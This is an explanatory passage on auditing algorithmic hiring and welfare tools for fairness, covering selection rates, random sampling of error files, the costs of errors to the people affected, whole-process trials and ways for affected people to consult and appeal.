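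A paired experiment that changes only an applicant's stated race can miss gaps that arise in other ways. The pymetrics models scored game results, so such a change would not have affected their recommendations. Yet the models recommended Black applicants much less often for some jobs. An evaluator therefore needs both paired experiments and selection rates.

### Errors, costs and the whole decision

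Reading the files of people a model got wrong can reveal causes that error rates don't, such as an outdated address or a gap in employment due to illness. The evaluator should draw the files at random from each group. A random sample of 60 errors has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that causes 5% of errors. Reviewing only appealed cases would miss people who didn't know how to appeal or didn't have the time.

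The evaluator should also estimate how much each kind of error harms the people affected. Suppose a benefits office wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 valid claims in each of two groups, so the false positive rates are equal. If an investigation delays payment by one week in the first group but by four weeks in the second, whose documents come from abroad, the total delay is 50 weeks in the first group and 200 in the second. Ragnedda and Ruiu would also count work that the tool shifts to claimants. If the tool saves the office 400 hours but each of the 100 wrongly flagged people spends eight hours collecting documents, those people lose 800 hours, twice as much time as the office saves.

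A trial of the whole decision process shows whether introducing the tool makes things better or worse. An employer could randomly assign vacancies to recruiters with or without the tool and compare whom they hire and how well the new employees do. If hiring with the tool has an impact ratio of 0.85, the tool may still be an improvement if recruiters without it have a ratio of 0.75.

Such trials have to be large. If about 5% of applicants get a job, an employer needs about 15,000 applicants from each group in each half of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change in the gap between the groups' hiring rates. It needs more applicants if it randomises by vacancy, because applicants for the same vacancy face the same recruiters. Most employers would have to run the trial jointly with others.

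### A say for the people affected

None of these tests can establish whether the objective is acceptable. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and what would happen without the system. They also argue that the people affected should be able to influence the objective before an institution starts using the system, not just report harm afterwards. The EU's act encourages affected people's participation in assessments of high-risk systems "where appropriate" but doesn't always require it.

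Consultation can uncover harms that developers don't know about, but it may not produce agreement. In surveys, people's views on whether an algorithm is fair depend heavily on whether it gives them a favourable result. Consultation also has little effect if the institution can ignore it, as Amsterdam did when it continued with Smart Check even though the welfare recipients' council opposed it.

People also need a way to challenge decisions once the system is in use. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to check that the people affected can see the relevant information, correct their data and reach a responsible human who can change the result. An auditor can test this by submitting trial appeals and counting how many real appeals each group makes, how long they take and how many succeed. A low number of appeals doesn't necessarily mean few errors. When state auditors in New York made test calls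 to the city's hotline about automated hiring tools, 75% never reached the agency responsible.
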